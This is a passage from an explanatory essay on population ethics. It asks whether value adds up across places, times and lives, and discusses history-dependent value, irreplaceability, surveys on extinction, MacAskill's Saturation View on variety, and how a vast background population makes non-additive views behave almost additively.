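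The company's engineer might answer that two landscapes that are exactly alike must be equally valuable. Elliot replies that the engineer is assuming that events at other places and times can't affect what a landscape is worth. His reply is fair, because the engineer's principle is the duplicate test, which describes what separability requires without giving a reason to believe in it.

Suppose the wild dunes are worth 10 per decade and mining leaves nothing there for twenty years. If a perfect restoration is also worth 10 per decade, the total loss is 20, however long the dunes then last. If the restored dunes are worth only 7 because people made them, the loss keeps growing, to 44 after a century and 314 after a thousand years. The two sides therefore disagree more the longer the future is, and they would disagree about anything else later generations might try to repair.

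Elliot also points out that experts can often spot a restoration, and describes long admiring a stand of mountain ash before learning that people had planted it after a fire, which explained why the trees were so uniform. This doesn't support the case against separability, because any difference in the trees exists in the present, and a sum over times can count it.

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) goes further than Elliot and defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something of *greater* value could replace them. One reason is that we can value something as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value in it. Another is that it may have a special relation to us. But a large enough improvement can still justify a replacement.

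Suppose a valley can hold either an oak wood, worth 10 per century, or a beech wood, worth 11. Suppose also that replacing one with the other makes the history worse by 2, even if it happens overnight and harms nobody. These are the values of the second century:

| | Oaks in the second century | Beeches in the second century |
|---|---|---|
| Oaks in the first century | 10 | 9 |
| Beeches in the first century | 8 | 11 |

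The better wood for the second century is whichever one was there in the first. This reversal doesn't depend on duplicates. If Cohen's bias describes what makes histories better, we should expect similar reversals wherever one valuable thing could replace another.

But Cohen may be making a claim about how to treat valuable things, not about which outcomes are better. Cohen grants that the replacement is more valuable and says we have reason to keep the original anyway. A promise can similarly bind us even if breaking it wouldn't make the outcome worse. Someone who reads Cohen this way can rank the beeches higher in both rows and still refuse to cut down the oaks. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that consequentialists, who think we should always bring about the best outcome, can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance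 as a source of final value. They then don't need a special duty to conserve, but they do have to give up separability, because a thing's historical significance depends on what happened earlier.

*Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that standard theories of value fit our judgments about Cohen's own cases just as well as Cohen's view does, but that another case, Mirrored Histories, does favour Cohen's view for people who already share Cohen's attitude. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) conclude that the view gives no sweeping objection to enhancing people with drugs or genetic technology, and may even support enhancements that preserve what is valuable about human beings.

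### Is it just sentiment?

Most of us wouldn't swap the people we love for exact copies. In *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, Grau imagines that a close friend is about to move to a planet just like Earth, where they'll have the same kind of life and success. You will never hear from them again, but an exact duplicate will take over your friend's job and have dinner with you. Most people find this disturbing, and Grau thinks it's because you and your friend share a history that nobody else can have.

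An object's history can matter without making the object irreplaceable. As Grau notes, a collector might want a guitar that Jimi Hendrix played and not care which one. A new copy wouldn't satisfy this collector. This preference is enough to break separability because it depends on the guitars' past.

A separabilist can reply that the friend's departure is a loss to *you*. Your friend and the duplicate are both doing well, and a stranger who compares the two histories might find nothing to regret. Love gives us preferences that other people have no reason to share. Grau holds that such attachments are partly unreasoned but not irrational. If so, you may be entitled to want your friend back, but it doesn't follow that the world would be better if they returned.

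The holist can reply that the duplicate remembers holidays with you that they never had, and many people think a friendship built on false memories is worse than a real one, whoever is judging. This view isn't obviously sentimental, but it doesn't easily extend to pens and sand dunes, which have no memories.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, explains why we have reason to keep particular objects in a way that fits well with separability. We become attached to things that are part of our lives, even things of little value, and losing them hurts. That is a reason to keep an object someone is attached to rather than one nobody cares about. The pain happens at a particular time and place, so we can include it in a sum of value across space and time.

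These explanations have different implications if the swap is secret. Suppose someone replaces your Vermeer with a perfect copy and nobody ever finds out. Nobody is pained, so Quigley's reason doesn't apply. Elliot says you have still lost something of value. People who agree with Elliot have a genuine counterexample to separability, but they should be cautious about the intuition behind it. Like the intuition about punishment, it may be left over from ordinary life, where copies are never perfect and secrets tend to come out.

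### Being the only one

Something can also be unique in the plain sense that nothing else is like it, as with a stamp that sells for millions because only one copy exists. If this kind of uniqueness adds final value, then a thing's value depends on what exists elsewhere, perhaps in another galaxy.

If uniqueness adds value, however, it can be good to destroy valuable things. Suppose a stamp is worth 5 if it is the only copy, and each is worth 1 if there are two. Burning one of the two then raises their total value from 2 to 5. Bradford, in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, notes that the idea that uniqueness enhances value is in tension with another very plausible one, that we have some reason to promote what is good. A stamp dealer might burn the second copy for the money, but it's much harder to believe that we should hope there is no second *Mona Lisa* on a distant planet, on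 the grounds that it would make ours less valuable.

Something can be irreplaceable without being the only one of its kind. Grau reports an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who imagined meeting an exact duplicate of his daughter. Frankfurt wasn't sure how he would react, but he was sure he wouldn't decide that he had been wrong to love her as he did. *Irreplaceable Value* (Bradford 2024) accordingly defines irreplaceable value in terms of good features that nothing can ever have again. If the *Mona Lisa* burned, new paintings might restore the amount of value in the world but would not fully replace what was lost. If the feature that can't recur is a fact about the painting's origin, the example raises the same problem as Lincoln's pen.

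### Children, copies and artworks

Even young children sometimes refuse to accept a copy in place of the original. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom used a conjuring trick that seemed to produce an identical copy of any object. Children were less willing to accept a copy of an object they were emotionally attached to than a copy of a favourite toy. In a second study, children often valued an object that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II above its copy, but showed no such preference for another kind of valuable object.

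These children weren't just loyal to their own things, since none of them owned the Queen's. But a child who wants their own blanket back isn't necessarily judging that the world is better with it. In a related study by Susan Gelman and Natalie Davidson, which *Developing Hierarchical Schemas and Building Schema Chains Through Practice Play Behavior* summarises, children mostly chose their own toy over an identical new one, but picked the new one when choosing for the experimenter. Perhaps they thought the old toy was special only to them, or just didn't want to give it away.

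For *Art and Authenticity* (2012), George Newman and Paul Bloom ran five experiments in which they asked adults about imaginary originals and duplicates. They varied the kind of object (a painting or a piece of furniture, for example) and how the original and the copy were made. They concluded that people value originals more because an original artwork results from a unique creative act and because the artist has physically touched it.

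The creative act is in the past, so someone who values a painting for its own sake because of that act has history-dependent values. The effect of touch is less clear. If people feel that the artist left something in the canvas, they are imagining a difference in the present object, so they don't think of the two paintings as duplicates. Anyone who took "value" to mean price might only have been guessing what collectors would pay.

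### Human extinction

Extinction is the largest irreversible loss that researchers have asked people about. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the opposite, because only the second war would end human history.

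Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, so that recovery would seem more plausible. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, the 80 per cent catastrophe and extinction. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The table shows the percentage who chose the last two, and so found extinction uniquely bad.

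| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44 | 35 | | |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47 | 29 | | |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | | |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and wonderful future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

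Parfit was right about most people. Every other version raised the percentage in both the British and American samples, although the effect of sterilisation fell just short of statistical significance in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences.

Parfit's answer and the usual one are both compatible with additivity, because they add up value over different regions. Suppose humanity would otherwise last for a hundred generations, each worth 1. The smaller catastrophe destroys 0.8 at once and, say, another 1.2 before the population recovers, for a total of 2. Extinction destroys all 100, so the first difference is 2 and the second is 98, which gives Parfit's answer. Someone who counts only the people alive now gets 0.8 for the first difference and 0.2 for the second, which gives the usual answer.

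The large effect of the wonderful future is what we'd expect if people care about how much future value extinction would prevent. An earlier survey of 183 Americans by the same team also supports this. People who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51. People who thought that a new happy person makes the world better also tended to find extinction bad, but with a correlation of only 0.22.

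There are some signs that finality matters too. Nearly twice as many people found extinction uniquely bad when it happened to zebras rather than humans, though few were probably thinking of the happy zebras who would never exist. They may care about there being zebras at all, or, as Schubert and colleagues suggest, they may be less distracted by the deaths of individual animals. The version with the wonderful future also told people that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, which the basic version didn't mention. We therefore can't tell how much of the rise came from the lost happiness and how much from this warning.

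Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people for their reasons more directly in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In samples from the United States and China, between 66 and 70 per cent of people thought extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. People thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they thought both would be bad. Those who endorsed the loss of progress as a reason may have been concerned about its finality or about the people who would have benefited from that progress, and their ratings don't show which.

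To separate the loss of lives from the finality of extinction, we have to keep the number of lives the same. Imagine human populations on two planets that will never be in contact, and a third planet where animals are suffering. Each human population is worth 10 if it survives. If both die out, the history is worse by another 50, because humanity is gone for good. We can either save the first population or relieve the animals' suffering, which is worth 30.

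If the second population is going to survive, saving the first adds only 10, so it's better to help the animals. If the second population is doomed, saving the first adds 60, so it's better to save the people. The people we could save would live the same lives in either case, but whether we should save them depends on a planet nobody can reach. Neither study included a case like this. Anyone who accepts both verdicts has to reject separability even between civilisations that never meet, where the arguments from promises and desert gave little reason to doubt it.

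## Is a repeated good worth as much as the first?

If saving a human population is worth more when no other is left, saving one may be worth less when thousands just like it exist. An additive view with the same standard for every region rules this out, because it makes the billionth copy of a wonderful life worth exactly as much as the first. Surprisingly, this implies that when resources are limited, the best possible history consists of one thing repeated over and over.

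### Why adding up leads to repetition

Suppose a civilisation has R units of resources and wants to make history as good as possible. Write v(x) for the value of filling a region with arrangement x and r(x) for the resources this uses, and count an empty region as zero. Let k be the most value per unit of resource that any arrangement can yield. No region's value can then exceed k times the resources it uses, so

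V = Σ v(xᵢ) ≤ k Σ r(xᵢ) ≤ kR

The civilisation can reach kR only by devoting all its resources to arrangements that yield k. If only one arrangement yields k, the best history consists entirely of copies of it.

| Arrangement | Resources | Value | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Fishing village | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| University town | 10 | 40 | 4 |

If a civilisation uses its 100 units to build ten identical university towns, the towns are worth 400 in total. Replacing one of them with two fishing villages lowers the total to 390. Diminishing returns within a region don't change this, because if doubling a town's size raises its value by only half, the civilisation should build a second town instead.

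The result has exceptions. If two arrangements tie for the most value per unit, a mixture of them is exactly as good as a monoculture. Each additional copy might also take more resources than the last, but it is more likely to take fewer, since most of the design work only has to be done once.

The repeated good could be a single moment of bliss if value adds up across moments, or a whole planet with its own arts, quarrels and friendships if value adds up only across planets. In *The Saturation View*, a reply to critics of the theory discussed below, one reader of MacAskill doesn't find it obviously worse to copy an improved Earth many times than to create a more varied universe.

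Giving up additivity isn't enough to avoid favouring repetition. *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), a draft by the philosopher Will MacAskill, derives a similar result from two other principles. Suppose three people lead different lives with welfare 8, 9 and 10. Raising the first two to 10 is an improvement, because two people gain and nobody loses. If only the levels of welfare matter, three different lives at 10 are as good as three copies of the best life. So the copies are better than the original three lives. Average utilitarianism accepts both principles, so it also favours the copies, even though it isn't separable.

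### One experience, replayed for ever

Many people find this prospect appalling. The best-known example is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, which argues that slightly wrong values would lead to a nearly worthless future. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, our desire not to do the same thing over and over. It replays one superb experience until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. Yudkowsky doesn't expect intelligence alone to prevent this, because most minds that pursue a goal efficiently would explore only while it helped them reach the goal, then mostly repeat the best option they had found.

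A commenter on *The Reified Referent*, a critique of MacAskill's theory, remembers reading Yudkowsky's example and wondering whether such a future was so bad. To the commenter, worrying about it seemed like disapproving of future people's taste in music, since the monotony bores only the person imagining it.

The commenter is right that nobody in the example has to be bored. Kent (2017) points out in *Replication Ethics* that we are less grateful for an eleventh orange than for the first because we get tired of oranges. But we can't get tired of copies we never meet, and a copy who remembers none of the others' lives can't get tired of living. Kent still finds it hard to escape the intuition that creating a billion identical lives is less good than creating a billion different ones.

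We may also exaggerate how dull repetition is. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) reports seven studies with 3,356 participants. In the first three, people visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted what it would be like to do the same thing again, while others did it again and found it less dull than the first group had predicted.

A taste for variety can even make people enjoy themselves less. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999) found in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety* that people switched to things they liked less, and enjoyed them less than they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite. But looking back, they preferred the varied sequences. They may have recognised something good about the sequence as a whole, or varied sequences may just leave better memories.

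It's also possible that boredom is a learned stand-in for keeping our options open. Someone who did only one thing forever would lose the skills and resources for dealing with surprises. If that is why we dislike repetition, the dislike could persist even when we imagine a world without surprises. An additive view can easily accommodate this, because losing options is bad because of its effects. Yudkowsky agrees that boredom is an accident of evolution, but thinks we now want novelty for its own sake.

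### Varied lives and different lives

In Yudkowsky's example, each life lacks variety and the lives are all alike. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, separates these two kinds of sameness by comparing two worlds where three people each have three equally good experiences.

| | Left World | Right World |
|---|---|---|
| Abe | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
| Betty | X, Y, Y | X, Y, Z |
| Caleb | X, Z, Z | X, Y, Z |

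Each experience occurs three times in both worlds, so someone who adds up value moment by moment will think the two worlds are equally good. Someone who wants each life to be varied will prefer Right World, while someone who minds people having duplicate lives may prefer Left World.

Preferring Right World conflicts with adding up value across moments, because it means Betty's second Y is worth less than her first. But, as with the shape of a life, we can still judge each life as a whole and then add up the lives. The best history then consists of copies of one richly varied life. According to Livermore, Bramble goes further, holding that purely repeated pleasures add nothing to how well a person's life goes. Even this view doesn't imply that one person's pleasures are worth less because someone else has had them.

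MacAskill argues that our preference for variety within a life also supports variety across lives. Suppose you could live for an extremely long time, and either have many different wonderful experiences or repeat the single best one. Many people would choose the variety, even if they knew they would never get bored. Utilitarians often hold that the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance. If so, we should want variety across the universe for the same reason that we want it in our own lives.

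Commenters on *The Saturation View* object to both steps. One would choose the better experience every time, provided they had no memory of having had it before. Another accepts that variety matters within a life but thinks we judge lives much more holistically than worlds. The second objection seems right, because neither a civilisation nor a universe has an interest in having a good life.

So we need lives that are already rich and varied to test whether duplication itself is bad. Livermore imagines a society that sends ships to distant stars, each carrying frozen embryos that will found a colony of about a million people. It can send many ships with genetically identical sets of embryos, or fewer ships with a different set on each. Colonies with identical sets of founders will stay very similar. The colonists don't mind this, and the plan with more ships produces more welfare. If you still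 prefer fewer, different colonies, you are rejecting separability across colonies.

In Kent's version, several 21-year-olds are about to die, and we can scan their brains and let them live on as computer simulations. We can either run the life of one of them, Alice, many times or give each person one life. Most of us would probably give each person one life, but partly because that is fairer to the others, as Kent recognises. In Livermore's case, by contrast, none of the colonists exists yet, so nobody loses a life they were hoping for.

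Kent also considers the stronger view that a second run of Alice's life adds nothing. One reason to believe this is that two identical computations might produce only one experience between them. But suppose one pixel in Alice's visual field briefly changes shade during the second run. There are now two slightly different experiences, and it's hard to believe such a small change could give the second run the full value of a new life. Kent concludes that if exact copies are worth less, near-copies should be too.

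There is little survey evidence on how common this preference is, and most of the other evidence is informal. Caviola and colleagues (2022) found in *Population ethical intuitions* that people think it is good to create new happy people, but the study was about the size and happiness of populations, not duplicate lives. *Population ethics and the value of variety* suggests that we find it hard to care much more about 100 identical copies of our universe than about one, but would find 100 equally good and interestingly different universes much more appealing. A survey testing this would have to make sure that people weren't imagining bored inhabitants or impoverished lives.

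### The Saturation View

MacAskill's theory, which he developed with Christian Tarsney and published as a draft in April 2026, gives variety a precise role. It starts with a space of possible types of experience, in which similar types are close together. (The types could also be types of life.) Each good experience adds its welfare to its own type and, with less weight, to types nearby. The total at type s is its intensity:

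I(s) = Σ uᵢ σ(tᵢ, s)

Here uᵢ is the welfare of experience i and tᵢ is its type. The weight σ is 1 for an experience's own type and falls to zero for types that are far enough away. A function φ then converts intensity into value. It rises more and more slowly and never exceeds 1. The value of the world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds

where I⁺ is the intensity of good experiences, I⁻ is the intensity of bad ones, and C(s) is the most value available at type s. The total of C over all types is finite.

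Suppose there are only two types of life, composers' and gardeners', and they are too different to affect each other. A composer's life has welfare 5 and a gardener's has welfare 4, and both use the same resources. If the intensity of a type is I, let its value be 100 × I/(I + 100). With enough resources for 100 lives, we get:

| Lives | Total welfare | Value on the Saturation View |
|---|---|---|
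| 100 composers | 500 | 83.3 |
| 100 gardeners | 400 | 80.0 |
| 50 of each | 450 | 138.1 |

Total utilitarians prefer the 100 composers, but the mixture is better under the Saturation View. Under this view, the first composer adds 4.8 units of value, the second adds 4.3, and the hundredth adds 0.14.

Giving each composer a front door of a different colour would hardly change these numbers, because their lives would still be very close together in the space of types. By contrast, if identical copies share a single experience, an exact copy adds nothing, but a copy with a different front door counts in full. A universe of nearly identical lives could then be almost ideal, which is what people who value variety wanted to avoid.

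### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit's route to the Repugnant Conclusion begins with a population of excellent lives. First, we make those lives slightly better and add a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Then we make everyone equally well off while raising average welfare. Each change seems to improve the world, but together they leave everyone with a life barely worth living.

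The Saturation View blocks the second step by assuming that barely good experiences can fill only a limited part of the space of types. Suppose that lives like those Parfit pictured, with potatoes to eat and Muzak to listen to, can add at most 20 to the value of the world, however many there are. Then they can never make up for losing our 50 composers and 50 gardeners, who are worth 138.1.

A critic commenting on *The Saturation View* calls this assumption ad hoc, since barely good lives might come in as many varieties as excellent ones. The Forethought draft replies that some experiences, such as creative insight, can't be barely good. It also argues that the space of types describes variety worth having, and that we can use our moral judgments, including our dislike of the Repugnant Conclusion, to decide what belongs in it. But if we use that dislike to define the space, the fact that the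 theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion is no longer independent evidence for the theory.

The first defence works better for experiences than for whole lives. A "rollercoaster" life can include creative insight and falling in love, along with enough misery to make it barely worth living overall. If the theory counts experiences, a large enough population of rollercoaster lives can be better than a smaller population of excellent lives. MacAskill accepts this version of the Repugnant Conclusion and is commissioning research on whether other people find it repugnant.

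Livermore suggests instead that the original conclusion repels us because we picture the larger population as people who are all alike. Livermore doubts that preferring the larger population would be so obviously repugnant if it were as varied as the smaller one. If Livermore is right, the Muzak world would be bad because of its sameness, which weakens the case for MacAskill's extra assumption.

The Saturation View also puts a ceiling on total value, which in the example is 200 for good lives. A one-in-a-million chance of an enormous happy population is therefore worth less than 0.0002, so we should never give up a guaranteed 138.1 for it. A total utilitarian who maximises expected value has to take that gamble if the population is large enough. Any theory with a ceiling lets us refuse the gamble, but here the ceiling has a rationale, because there are only so many kinds of good experience.

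### Very bad worlds

If suffering works in the same way as happiness, more of the same suffering eventually makes almost no difference. Suppose 10,000 people are being tortured in much the same way, each with welfare −50. By the formula we used for composers, their suffering lowers the value of the world by 99.980. Torturing another thousand people in that way increases the loss to 99.982. Suppose we also create one person with welfare 0.01, whose life is of a kind that doesn't exist yet. That life adds 0.010, so the two changes together make the world better.

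The Forethought draft calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and treats such worlds as the strongest argument against the theory. One solution is to keep the ceiling on happiness but let suffering add up without limit. But then no amount of happiness can make up for enough suffering, even if every sufferer's life is only barely bad. A tiny chance of enough suffering would also outweigh a nearly certain utopia, so the ceiling would no longer protect us from extreme gambles.

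The draft argues that any theory that limits badness and requires maximising expected value has a similar problem. Suppose you don't know whether the universe is empty or already full of suffering, and you can do something that would create one barely good life if it is empty and a trillion suffering people if it is full. On such a theory, this can be better than doing nothing. The argument shows that theories that don't value variety can have the problem too, but the verdict about the tortured people is still just as hard to accept.

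It's also unclear whether varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering. MacAskill weakly feels that a hell with many different tortures is worse than one that repeats the worst of them, but says the theory could instead treat all suffering as a single type. Variety then wouldn't make suffering worse, but if the badness of suffering saturated, more suffering would still add little to it. Livermore prefers to count suffering in full however common it is. Happiness and suffering would then follow different rules, and Livermore sees no obvious reason against that.

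### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that nobody benefits from variety. If we change one of two identical excellent lives into a different and slightly worse one, the person living it is worse off and nobody is better off. *The Reified Referent* illustrates the objection with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, they both eat a wonderful meal. In the other, one of them has an equally enjoyable foot massage instead. Neither person has any reason to prefer one world to the other, yet on the Saturation View the second world is better.

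MacAskill replies that variety is good as a pattern, and that if nothing can be good unless somebody benefits, then art, knowledge and nature have no value beyond what they do for people. The reply is fair, because people who think that desert or Lincoln's pen matters for its own sake also care about more than who benefits. But someone who cares only about welfare can consistently reject all of these values, and the sealed rooms show what they are rejecting.

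Valuing variety can also conflict with treating people equally. Livermore imagines a medicine that can save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, homogeneous population. Variety is a reason to save the small group, but Livermore thinks equal respect may outweigh it. MacAskill prefers to count experiences rather than lives, partly because counting lives would favour people with unusual lives, even when people with more ordinary lives were worse off and could gain more.

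### Copies on distant planets

The Saturation View implies that what we should do here can depend on people we will never meet. Suppose we can add either a composer or a gardener to an otherwise empty planet.

| On a distant planet | Value of adding a composer here | Value of adding a gardener here |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 100 composers | 0.14 | 3.8 |

The distant composers reverse the ranking even though they don't affect anyone here. Tarsney and colleagues say that the less separable a theory is, the more open it is to objections like the one about ancient Egyptians.

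MacAskill replies that such violations are local because on the Saturation View, unlike the average view, only similar lives affect the value of adding another. A distant planet of gardeners wouldn't change how much value a composer's life adds here. He thinks similar lives should affect that value. If perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would seem natural to create something new rather than another replica.

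The theory can also let value rise almost in proportion to welfare until the number of similar experiences is enormous. One function that does this is

φ(x) = x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k)

With k = 10, φ is still within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line when it is halfway to its limit. If reaching that point takes trillions of trillions of similar experiences, we can ignore the Egyptians' experiences and treat value as additive in ordinary decisions.

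Another commenter on the forum version of the theory replied that the Repugnant Conclusion also depends on enormous populations. If it counts against total utilitarianism, then the strange results of enormous numbers of similar people should count against the Saturation View. This seems right. Under the Saturation View, a person with a deep and happy life could add almost nothing to the value of the world because similar people exist elsewhere, and a victim's torture could hardly matter because others have suffered in the same way.

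Making value level off more slowly also weakens the case against repetition. While value is still nearly proportional to welfare, 100 composers are better than 50 composers and 50 gardeners, as total utilitarianism implies. If it takes trillions of trillions of similar lives for copies to lose much of their value, a trillion copies of the best life could be better than a trillion different lives that are slightly less good. People who recoil from a hundred identical universes probably want copies to lose value sooner than that. But the sooner copies lose value, the more our choices depend on whether there are similar beings in places we can't observe.

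## Does it matter in a very large universe whether value is additive?

The universe probably contains far more lives than we could ever affect. If the population beyond our reach is large enough, many non-additive views rank our options almost exactly as some additive view would. This simplifies what looks like a serious practical problem for non-additive views: what we should do seems to depend on lives we know nothing about.

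### Why averages start to add up

Tarsney and Thomas prove this by separating the people our choice affects from a background population, which contains the same number of people at each level of welfare whatever we do. Suppose the background has Z people with average welfare c, and we add n people. The average then changes by

Σ(w − c) / (n + Z)

where w is the welfare of each person we add. The top of this fraction is a sum to which each new person contributes separately. The bottom depends on how many people we add, but if Z is enormous, it hardly changes. Ranking our options by the average is then nearly the same as ranking them by the sum on top, which is critical-level utilitarianism with c as the threshold a life has to pass to improve the world.

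Suppose ten people have welfare 1. We can either double their welfare or leave them as they are and create 1,000 people with welfare 1.5. Everyone in the background has welfare 0.

| Background population | Average if we double the ten | Average if we add 1,000 | Gain from adding ÷ gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.75 | 75 |
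| 100,000 | 0.00020 | 0.015 | 149 |
| 10 million | 0.0000020 | 0.00015 | 150 |

Under critical-level utilitarianism with a threshold of 0, doubling adds 10 and creating the new people adds 1,500, or 150 times as much. As the background population grows, the ratio under the average view approaches 150 too. Without a background, doubling is better under the average view however many new people are created at 1.5, but a background of four people is enough to reverse the ranking.

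The objection about ancient Egyptians still applies. If the background average were 1.6 instead of 0, each of the thousand new people would count as −0.1, and creating them would make the world worse. Average utilitarians therefore need to know how well everyone else lives. A large background removes only the dependence between the things we can affect, so the value of creating one person no longer depends on how many others we create.

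This also brings back conclusions that average utilitarians hoped to avoid. If the background average is 0, the result is a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. If it is above 0, the result is a preference for adding a few miserable lives over many mildly good ones. Tarsney and Thomas point out that any additive view of the kind they study has only one of these two problems.

### Which views does this cover?

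| Non-additive view | Additive view it approaches |
|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | Critical-level utilitarianism, with the background average as the threshold |
| Variable-value views, on which each extra person adds less | The same |
| Egalitarian views that subtract a penalty for inequality | Prioritarianism, with weights that depend on welfare in the background |
| Rank-discounting with a minimum weight above zero | Total utilitarianism |

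In the egalitarian case, most of the inequality a new person creates is between them and people in the background. Since the background is fixed, this inequality depends only on the new person's own welfare. Rank-discounting gives people less weight the better off they are compared with everyone else. If many people in the background are worse off than anyone we affect, everyone we affect gets close to the minimum weight.

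If the weights instead fall towards zero, Tarsney and Thomas find that the view can approach an extreme view that always puts the worse off first. For example, if the background is a vast number of people at 100, adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. The extreme view is separable, but it can't be represented as a sum of ordinary numbers.

The results apply to finite populations whose value depends only on how many people there are at each level of lifetime welfare. The measure of inequality must change smoothly. As the background population grows, its average welfare must stay the same for average and variable-value views, and its whole distribution of welfare must stay the same for the other views. How large the background needs to be depends on the options being compared.

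### Is the background large enough?

Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, compared with about 10¹⁰ people today. Even if we give animals less weight for having shorter lives and fewer cortical neurons, the figure is still about 10¹³.

If humanity stays at its present size for another billion years, there will be about 10¹⁷ more people, which is fewer than the number of mammals that have already lived. But if humanity settles other galaxies, its future population could be far larger than everything that has ever lived on Earth. In that case, the background can outnumber the future population only if there is a lot of life elsewhere. The whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, at least about 99 per cent of them are in the background.

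Suppose there is an even chance of a catastrophe that would prevent those 10¹⁷ future lives, whose average welfare would be 2, while the current generation's is 1. Critical-level utilitarians with a threshold of 0 would say that the current generation should give up 2 per cent of its welfare to reduce the risk by one in a billion. On Tarsney and Thomas's figures, an average utilitarian would give up only two parts in a billion if there were no background population, about four parts in a million if there were 10¹³ background lives at welfare 0, and 2 per cent if there were 10²⁰. A background of 10¹³ therefore makes the average utilitarian's figure two thousand times larger, but it is still five thousand times smaller than the additive one.

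These figures assume that we know how large the background is. Tarsney and Thomas leave open what happens if we don't. Suppose that, in the choice between doubling and adding, the background contains either nobody or ten million people with welfare 0. If it's empty, doubling raises the average by 1 and adding raises it by about 0.5. If it contains ten million people, neither option raises the average by more than 0.0002. Someone who maximises the expected average should therefore double the ten people's welfare unless the chance of an empty background is below about 1 in 3,400. In effect, they should act as if the universe were small even when it probably isn't. But past life on Earth limits how small the background can be. Even without counting animals, about 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, more than ten times as many as are alive today.

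In an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas suggest that if the universe is infinite, average utilitarians who can affect only a finite part of it should follow the critical-level view exactly. This requires a way to define average welfare across an infinite population, such as taking the average over larger and larger regions.

### Why bounded views become nearly linear

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* makes a similar argument about views that put an upper limit on the value of the universe. On such a view, each additional good thing eventually adds less value than the one before. But if the universe already contains a vast amount of value, humanity affects only a short stretch of the curve relating good things to total value. Because the curve is smooth, that stretch is almost straight, so each good thing humanity adds is worth almost as much as the one before.

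Suppose a total amount of good G has value G/(G + 100), which never reaches 1. If nothing of value exists elsewhere, humanity's first 100 units add 0.5 and its next 100 add only 0.17. If a million units already exist elsewhere, humanity's second 100 units add 99.98 per cent as much value as its first 100.

People often adopt a limit on total value so that they can reject small chances of enormous gains, but this may not work in a large universe. If there is no value elsewhere, a guaranteed 100 units is far better than a one-in-a-thousand chance of 200,000. If there are already a million units elsewhere, the gamble is better by about 1.7 to 1.

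### Counting only the difference we make

One way to escape this result is to put the limit on the difference humanity makes, instead of on the value of the whole universe. Then it doesn't matter how much good there is elsewhere. The cost is that we can end up choosing an option that is worse for the world. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, illustrate this with a coin toss. Here is a version of their example, with the total value of the world in each case:

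| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Plan A | 20 | 10 |
| Plan B | 10 | 22 |

Plans A and B each have an even chance of leaving the world with a value of 10. Otherwise, A leaves it at 20 and B at 22, so B is better for the world. But A is certain to make a difference of 10, while B is equally likely to make a difference of 0 or 22. If a difference of d is worth d/(d + 10), A is worth 0.5 and B is worth only 0.34 on average.

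People who reason like this can also defeat their own purpose collectively. Suppose two people can each save two lives for certain, with a small harm as a side effect, or take a gamble that saves either four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. Both choose the safe option, but gambling would have saved the same four lives without the harm. Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences can't be purely benevolent, though they leave open whether something else might justify them.

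Average utilitarians might try to avoid this result by averaging only over people in their causal future. Tarsney and Thomas give an example in which this leads two people with the same values to work against each other. The first can create someone at welfare 0 who will die before the second person chooses, or someone at −1 who will live afterwards. The second can then create three people at 5 or one person at 6.

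If the first person creates the life at 0, the second ignores that life and creates the one person at 6. The first would prefer the three people at 5, and can get them only by creating the life at −1, because the second then needs more good lives to bring the average back up. Both would have preferred the life at 0 and the three at 5 to the result, which is the life at −1 and the three at 5.

### What a large universe doesn't change

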